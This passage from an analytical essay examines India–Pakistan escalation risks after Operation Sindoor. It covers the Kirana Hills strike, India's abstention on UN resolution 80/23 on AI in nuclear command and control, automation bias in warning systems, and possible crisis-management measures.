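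The planning of Sindoor lends the warning some support. According to Chauhan's later account, reported in The Caravan's *A former chief of defence staff's porous account of Operation Sindoor* (2026), the military chiefs first planned to use only drones, loitering munitions (drones that circle in search of a target and then dive into it) and guided artillery shells. Then Modi asked for something "big", and Rajnath Singh insisted on adding Bahawalpur, which was beyond the range of these weapons. India had to send aircraft, and it lost some. Chauhan told Deshpande that India now has drones that can reach Bahawalpur. The next government to consider such a strike won't have to risk a pilot. That could also remove a danger, since the worst hours of the 2019 crisis followed a pilot's capture.

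### Policy and doctrine since the ceasefire

On 12 May 2025 Modi said that India had only paused Operation Sindoor. He said India would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war, make no distinction between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them, and refuse to give in to "nuclear blackmail". Sood reads this as notice to Pakistan's military that India may target it from the start next time.

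Chauhan told Deshpande that the policy requires India to attribute an attack quickly and respond, and that planners who had chosen nine targets from a list of 40 to 60 would now need many more. He also tied the policy to nuclear doctrine, saying that no first use "expands the envelope of action for us" and that India would retaliate massively if Pakistan used nuclear weapons. On this view, India can fight a larger conventional war because its nuclear threat discourages Pakistan from ending that war with a nuclear weapon. This is nearly the reverse of Pakistan's full-spectrum deterrence, which is meant to prevent the conventional war, and each policy works only if the other government backs down first.

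Quick attribution would also shorten a delay that proved useful in 2025. A government that has promised to treat an attack as an act of war will find it harder to spend two weeks establishing who was behind it, and foreign diplomats will have less time to step in.

The armed forces issued a joint doctrine for multi-domain operations on 27 August 2025. It covers land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the "cognitive" domain of information and persuasion. USI highlights the doctrine's emphasis on "decision superiority", which roughly means making better decisions than the enemy, and making them sooner. Bakshi (2026), writing for CLAWS, says the aim is to present adversaries with "simultaneous dilemmas across all domains". *Defence Forces Vision 2047*, a long-term plan that Rajnath Singh released in March 2026, likewise calls for the forces to move from "information superiority" to "decision superiority",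 according to the summary in Vision IAS's *Defence Minister released Defence Forces Vision 2047* (2026).

Chauhan also told The Week that India could not spend $35 billion in twelve days, as he said the Americans had done in Iran, and needed to "fight smarter, shorter wars". He added that India must still prepare for long wars because of its disputed land borders.

Simultaneous dilemmas are hard to reconcile with exit management. Commanders who face attacks on their radars, networks and airfields all at once will struggle to decide what to do, as India intends. But India also needs those commanders to notice that its strikes are limited and to conclude that they can safely stop. The more thoroughly India disrupts Pakistan's decisions, the less it can count on Pakistan to judge correctly whether to stop.

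### Does the argument hold?

The most obvious evidence in Chauhan's favour is that the conflict ended after four days without nuclear threats, but one crisis can't show much. Even if the chance of nuclear use in each crisis of this kind were as high as one in ten, there would still have been a 53 per cent chance (0.9^6) that all six since 1998 would pass without it.

It is also unclear whether India's better information ended the fighting. American officials were telephoning both capitals, and the State Department called the result "a US brokered ceasefire". India insists that the two countries arranged the ceasefire between themselves. Chauhan says that Pakistan asked to talk because it was losing aircraft and airfields. He may be right, but heavy losses could have led Pakistan to ask for talks however quickly India learned of them.

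India tried to stop on 7 May, announcing that it had hit every target and was finished, but Pakistan kept fighting and the conflict lasted three more days. On 10 May, India kept striking after Pakistan asked to talk. Chauhan has put that request at various times between 9:15 and 10 a.m., and he told The Week that Indian operations continued until about 12:30 p.m. When the air chief asked whether he should still strike the Sargodha air base, Chauhan replied "Go ahead" and asked him for two more targets. He explained the principle in an August 2026 lecture, which Brut's *Operation Sindoor* quotes at length, saying that "the last strike or the winning note will always be delivered by us".

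Good information allowed India to choose to stop when it was ahead, which was a success on Chauhan's terms. It worked because Pakistan did not retaliate after India's last strike. If Pakistan's generals also aim to stop when they are ahead, neither side will have a reason to stop first.

Chauhan's account of Pakistan seems to conflict with his own argument that a commander who doesn't know what he has hit keeps attacking. He says the Pakistanis were "completely blind" and did not know what they had hit until about 14 or 15 May, which by that reasoning should have made the conflict more dangerous. He answers that Pakistan could see the damage on its own side, and that this, together with its ignorance of what it had achieved, persuaded it to telephone India. That may be right, but a government that sees its airfields burning and cannot tell whether its replies are working might also decide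 that its conventional forces have failed, which is the situation Pakistan keeps nuclear weapons for.

Pakistan may not have been so blind. Sood cites early assessments that China gave it critical help with real-time information. Chauhan calls this speculation, but The Wire reports that he conceded in his August lecture that Pakistan "did come to know" when India moved some of its BrahMos missile units. In November 2026 Pakistan's military said that it was also incorporating AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan capable of intercepting any drones sent from Afghanistan, India* (2026). If Chauhan is right about the value of knowing what one has hit, India should welcome some of these capabilities, but it is unlikely to because the same systems would help Pakistan aim its weapons.

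### Kirana Hills

Chauhan himself provided the most damaging evidence against the official argument. Many analysts believe that Pakistan stores nuclear weapons in the Kirana Hills, about ten kilometres north of Sargodha. In May 2025, after reports of a strike on the hills, Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who directed India's air operations, said, "we have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." Chauhan told journalists in Singapore that India had been quite certain none of its weapons would go astray. In June 2026 he was still citing India's precision as proof, telling Deshpande that a force able to hit a target two metres square could not hit the hills "unless you really want to".

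In his lecture of 25 August 2026, he offered a different explanation. India had sent loitering munitions to look for radars around Sargodha. Such a weapon can search for about two hours, and if it finds nothing, it comes down somewhere. "It must have come and hit one of those hills," he said, according to Telangana Today's *Loitering munition may have hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2026).

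Chauhan still maintains that India did not target the hills, and nothing he said contradicts that. But his case for speed depends on India having known within minutes what it hit, and fifteen months later he was still using Pakistani pictures of smoke to work out what had happened at the conflict's most sensitive site. The Caravan's analysis concludes that the lecture drew attention to the danger of accidental escalation rather than proving that India can safely fight a conventional war under the nuclear shadow.

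Other Indians took the disclosure differently. In webindia123's *'Anil Chauhan made Operation Sindoor's success clear'* (2026), Commodore Ranjit Rai, a former director of naval operations and intelligence, said it showed that the operation had been a total success. In Prokerala's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026), the former diplomat K. P. Fabian thought Pakistan might have taken the drone's movements for a planned attack on its nuclear weapons. He thought the military was hinting that this had frightened Pakistan into asking for a ceasefire. In the same article, Dhruv Katoch, a retired major general, noted that the United States became seriously concerned only after the hit.

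If Fabian is right, an accident helped end the war by making Pakistan fear for its nuclear weapons. Planning on a repeat would be irresponsible, because the same fear might lead Pakistan to disperse the weapons or prepare to use them.

Chauhan told The Week in May 2026 that the fighting had come nowhere near the nuclear threshold and that nobody uses a nuclear weapon within hours of the start of conventional operations. He also said Pakistan had since created an Army Rocket Force to separate its conventional missiles from its nuclear ones. If that separation is real, an Indian strike on a missile unit would be less likely to hit a nuclear weapon. In August he was more worried. "I think we should not take the nuclear angle very lightly," he said, and he urged both countries not to target nuclear sites in conventional operations.

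That is a sensible rule, but India can apply it only to sites it knows about. When reporters asked Bharti about the Kirana Hills in 2025, he thanked them for telling him there was a nuclear installation there. He was probably joking, but Pakistan has good reason to hide where its weapons are. A drone that runs out of fuel will also come down wherever it is at the time.

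## Late 2025 to 2026: AI in nuclear command and the argument over decision time

On 1 December 2025, nearly seven months after the ceasefire, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 covers the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to authorise and release nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, including India's.

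The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) begins by warning that AI-driven decision-making could leave people with less control and less time, above all when deciding whether to launch, and that AI systems can malfunction, be hacked or produce false outputs. The Assembly therefore "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including any that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines that confirm this and rule out systems that start a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves. It also asks for confidence-building measures and put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding.

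According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the text or abstained, which would mean that China and Pakistan abstained along with India. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records eight states voting against the paragraph that put the subject on the next agenda.

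### Why India abstained

The Assembly's disarmament committee had already voted on the text, and in November India (2025) briefly explained its abstention there. It acknowledged that AI in NC3 "raises questions" and made four points.

India's position is that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans". This agrees with the resolution, so it hardly explains why India abstained. India presumably said it so that nobody would read the abstention as a wish to automate a launch.

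India also said that AI in NC3 is complex and that states do not share an understanding of the concepts. This is a fair complaint, since some governments would say that giving a prime minister thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation counts as human control, and others would not. But the resolution proposes talks to develop common understandings, so the complaint is also a reason to hold them.

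India's third point was that AI could improve NC3, but it gave no examples. In ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), Sameer Patil, who directs ORF's technology and security centre, and Rahul Rawat, a research assistant there, suggest better early warning, fewer false alarms and perhaps the prevention of accidental launches. The resolution would allow all of these under human oversight. But India has a point about the text's balance, because the benefits listed in the resolution mostly concern disarmament, such as verification, and none is an improvement to command itself.

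Finally, India said that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. Its later statements link this to AI's value in reducing poverty. That is a good reason to be careful about condemning AI in general, but it has little to do with missile warning.

India's promise is narrower than some others. The resolution takes note of two earlier ones, and the four compare as follows:

| Source | What humans control |
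|---|---|
| India, November 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| United States and China, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| France and Britain | Every action critical to informing or executing the decision |
| Resolution 80/23 | NC3 systems as a whole |

India has therefore left itself free to use AI for detecting launches, assessing damage, ranking options and routing messages. Suppose software classified an attack on India as nuclear, listed the Indian forces that had survived and recommended a target list, and the prime minister approved it. India would have kept its promise even if nobody had checked any of the software's output.

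The 2003 doctrine already reserves the decision for the civilian Political Council, so the promise adds nothing new about who decides. Neither text covers how the Council gets its information.

In *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026), Nichole Ballawar, a policy analyst formerly associated with India's foreign ministry, interprets the abstention more generously, as a demand for a more inclusive process that accounts for nuclear-armed states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That fits India's long record of objecting to unequal treaties, but India mentioned neither the treaty nor the process in its explanation, so this is a guess about motive. Ballawar makes a stronger case that heavy automation would undermine India's own doctrine, which depends on deliberate political decisions.

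### From "would" to "should"

Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri, India's most senior career diplomat, repeated the promise at the Conference on Disarmament on 24 February 2026, saying India had "clarified" that humans would make the decision to use nuclear weapons (India, 2026). He also called human judgement and oversight "essential" wherever armed forces use AI, but did not apply this principle to nuclear forces. His separate paragraph on nuclear command mentions only the final decision. Applying the principle to nuclear forces would also cover warning and assessment, and would bring India close to accepting the resolution's demands.

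In October, Manish Tewari, an opposition Congress member of parliament, delivered India's statement on nuclear weapons to the disarmament committee. According to Times of Oman's *India calls for legally binding framework for nuclear disarmament at UN* (2026), Tewari said that AI in nuclear command raises "real questions" and that India supports the principle that the decision "should be taken by humans".

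"Should" states a rule for every nuclear power, so it is a slightly weaker description of India's own arrangements than "would", which describes what India will do. The difference deserves little weight, because probably nobody in New Delhi meant to loosen the promise, and a general principle may have seemed more useful at the UN. But Tewari also said India was prepared to turn no first use into a multilateral legal arrangement, and the report records no similar offer for human control.

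Both speakers repeated India's older request that nuclear powers take their weapons off hair-trigger alert and stop aiming them at targets. India has proposed a resolution on this, "Reducing nuclear danger", every year since 1998. The Assembly passed it in December 2025 by 117 to 50, with 11 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will.

This request matters more for decision time than the promise about humans, because requiring a human decision does not guarantee time to make it. If crews need hours to prepare a missile, there are hours to discover a false alarm, whether software or a tired officer raised it. India's own programme, however, is moving partly the other way. Sood notes that India is developing canisters for its mobile missiles to reduce deployment time. A missile sealed in its launch tube is also harder to store apart from its warhead, and separate storage is one of the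 things that keeps India's force slow and safe.

### The other votes

India has been more willing to support resolutions on AI in conventional war. In 2025 it voted for a resolution on military AI in general, which passed 167 to 5, and for one on lethal autonomous weapons, which passed 164 to 6.

India had reservations about both. On the first, India (2025) abstained on two paragraphs because it considers armed conflict to be governed by humanitarian law and does not accept that human rights law creates obligations there. On the second, India (2025) said that autonomous weapons should be discussed at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose expert group in Geneva works by consensus, which gives any participant an effective veto. That veto probably appeals to the Indian government, whose Defence Ministry lists such weapons among its research areas.

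Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that the military AI resolution led to a meeting in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026, the first on the subject under UN auspices. In September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the agreement as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

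On 4 December 2026, a conference of the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. India, Pakistan and the other seven nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). India says the treaty creates no obligations for it.

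### Indian analysts and the Iran war

Patil and Rawat see "little indication" that India will automate NC3 in the short to medium term, because politicians control the weapons closely and India's defence AI is still at an early stage. They may well be right, but they also observe that states conceal their work in this area, so the lack of any sign is weak evidence that India won't automate.

They are more worried about the conditions under which people make the decision. As AI speeds up a crisis, leaders may take more risks and see more advantage in moving first. Yet they also conclude from the fighting in Ukraine and West Asia that India "cannot afford doctrinal rigidity" and should upgrade NC3. The upgrade is meant to keep command working after an attack, which would support no first use because leaders who trust their communications to survive can wait. A general call for agility is harder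 to judge, because it could equally justify faster warning and faster responses.

Sujan Chinoy, who heads MP-IDSA, told a defence forum in Beijing in September that AI was compressing the time available for decisions and creating vulnerabilities that urgently require global norms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Expert Urges Global Norms for Military AI Ahead of Battlefield Deployment* (2026). The armed forces' doctrine, by contrast, treats quicker decisions as an advantage. The two views are compatible if India wants faster decisions for its own forces and rules that bind every country, though other governments will notice that it wants both. The headline also treats battlefield deployment as still to come, but India had already used AI for targeting in May 2025.

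An April 2026 article in South Asian Voices, a site run by the Stimson Center in Washington, reports that American forces struck 2,000 targets in the first four days of the American and Israeli war with Iran, with AI tools reportedly helping to plan the strikes. The campaign against Islamic State had taken about six months to reach the same number. The article also describes an American strike on a school in Minab that killed nearly 170 civilians and reportedly relied on outdated data.

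General Chauhan drew a lesson about cost from that war, but the South Asian Voices article is about error. Sindoor's targeting software used 26 years of records, and old records may contain the kind of mistake that reportedly led to Minab. The article recommends that armies regularly audit and revalidate archived targets, which would probably be more useful than adopting another principle.

### What no first use and human authorisation can prevent

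Indian doctrine is best suited to a shortage of time to verify a warning, because its no-first-use policy lets India wait. Requiring human authorisation helps very little, because it doesn't slow down the missile. India's policy relieves the time pressure on Pakistan's leaders much less. If Indian software can find their launchers in minutes, they have only minutes to move or use them, and India's pledge doesn't rule out striking the launchers with conventional missiles.

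Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is different because it works through the human who is supposed to be the safeguard. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000 and detects 99 per cent of real attacks. Suppose also that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000. When the alarm sounds, the probability that it is real is

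0.0000099 ÷ (0.0000099 + 0.0001) ≈ 9%.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any rare event. Officers who have seen the system work perfectly for years will be inclined to believe it when it is most likely to be wrong.

India's no-first-use policy protects it from much of this, because the event that permits retaliation is a nuclear explosion, which can be detected without AI. The protection is weaker for the policy's exception for chemical and biological attacks. A disease outbreak might be natural, and working out whether it was an attack, and by whom, would take a great deal of analysis. Software could do much of that analysis before any human decided. India has not mentioned this case in its statements on AI.

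In conventional targeting, the bias has little to do with nuclear doctrine. South Asian Voices cites reports that Israeli personnel took about 20 seconds to verify each target proposed by an AI system. At the American rate of 500 targets a day, one person could do such checks in under three hours. Ten-minute checks would take about 83 hours, or eleven people working eight-hour shifts. An army able to strike 500 targets a day can surely find eleven people, so short checks of fixed targets are a choice. Mobile missile launchers are harder because they may leave during the check, and they are also the targets most likely to be carrying nuclear warheads.

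India's safeguards hardly address the danger that a conventional strike could look like an attack on Pakistan's nuclear weapons. South Asian Voices gives the example of software that mistakes one kind of launcher for another because rocket, artillery and missile systems can have similar signatures. Even if an Indian officer approved the strike and India had no intention of using nuclear weapons, Pakistan could still conclude that it was losing its deterrent, and Pakistan would then decide whether to escalate. The drone that probably hit the Kirana Hills shows that this kind of error can happen without AI.

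India's plans worsen this problem. Patil and Rawat report that India is developing "strategic non-nuclear capabilities". Sood ends his history of the crises with a list of technologies that could make deterrence more fragile, including dual-capable hypersonic missiles, missile defence, and surveillance good enough to support attacks on missiles before launch. He does not include AI, but it would help with nearly everything on the list. To Pakistan, accurate missiles, good surveillance and defences against any missiles that survive would together look like preparation for a first strike, even if India acquired each for some other reason.

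Sood's list also includes cyber operations that break into nuclear command networks. India's no-first-use policy may make it more vulnerable to these, because its deterrent depends on an order getting through after an attack. If Indian leaders doubted this would happen, they would have a reason to act sooner. Requiring human authorisation doesn't help if the humans are cut off or an intruder has altered what they see. An attack on a network that carries both conventional and nuclear messages could also alarm the country that owns it, even if the attacker cared only about the conventional ones.

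A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that India reconsider its no-first-use policy in light of severe cyber threats, much as it made exceptions for chemical and biological attacks in 2003. Such a change would probably make things worse. According to the commentary, cyber attacks are hard to attribute, and third parties could use AI to disrupt relations between India and an adversary. A nuclear threat against an attacker India cannot identify would deter very little and would give third parties a way to start a war.

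### Measures for India and Pakistan

The most specific proposals come from an article in South Asian Voices. It recommends that both armies use their existing hotlines for rapid clarification after an incident, and that political leaders talk at once when the intent behind a strike is unclear. It also recommends that the two countries reach an understanding about especially sensitive kinds of target, and require checks against several sources before striking anything that might be dual-capable.

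A missile's flight of a few minutes is too short for a hotline call, but a call could still come before any retaliation, which is when Pakistan would have needed one after the BrahMos accident. The understanding about targets is more difficult. The two governments can exchange lists of nuclear installations because reactors don't move, but neither will reveal where its mobile missiles are. They could agree not to attack a category of launcher without giving locations, but India would then worry that Pakistan was sheltering conventional missiles in that category. The agreement would work only if each country kept its nuclear and conventional missiles visibly separate.

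The resolution suggests a simpler step by urging more declarations like the American and Chinese one. India has already adopted nearly the same wording, so it would give up almost nothing by declaring jointly with Pakistan that humans will decide on nuclear use. Such a statement would not reduce most of the dangers above.

India opposes regional arms control. On 2 November 2026 the UN disarmament committee approved a draft resolution from Pakistan and Belarus on conventional arms control at the regional and subregional levels. The vote was 180 to 2, with no abstentions, and only India and Israel voted against (New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026). People familiar with the matter said India regards arms control as a global issue, has security concerns beyond the subregion, and cannot accept the notion of a conventional balance in South Asia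 (Mishra, *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution*, 2026). They denied any coordination with Israel and said India had held this position for nearly three decades.

Much of the objection is about China. A balance with Pakistan would limit forces that India also needs against China, which is stronger and would not have accepted any limits itself. The same argument applies to AI, particularly if China supplied Pakistan with real-time information during Sindoor. If India and Pakistan banned a type of targeting software, the ban would not cover a Chinese system that passed its results to Pakistani commanders.

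But a hotline procedure doesn't limit anyone's forces. India also does not seem to oppose every regional measure, since in 2025 the Assembly adopted without a vote a separate text on regional confidence-building measures that Pakistan spoke for. The more immediate obstacle is that Modi refuses to hold a dialogue with Pakistan because, as Sood quotes him, "terror and talks cannot coexist". Even under that policy, the two countries' directors general of military operations spoke on 10 May 2025 and the shooting stopped, so their hotline is the most likely place to begin.
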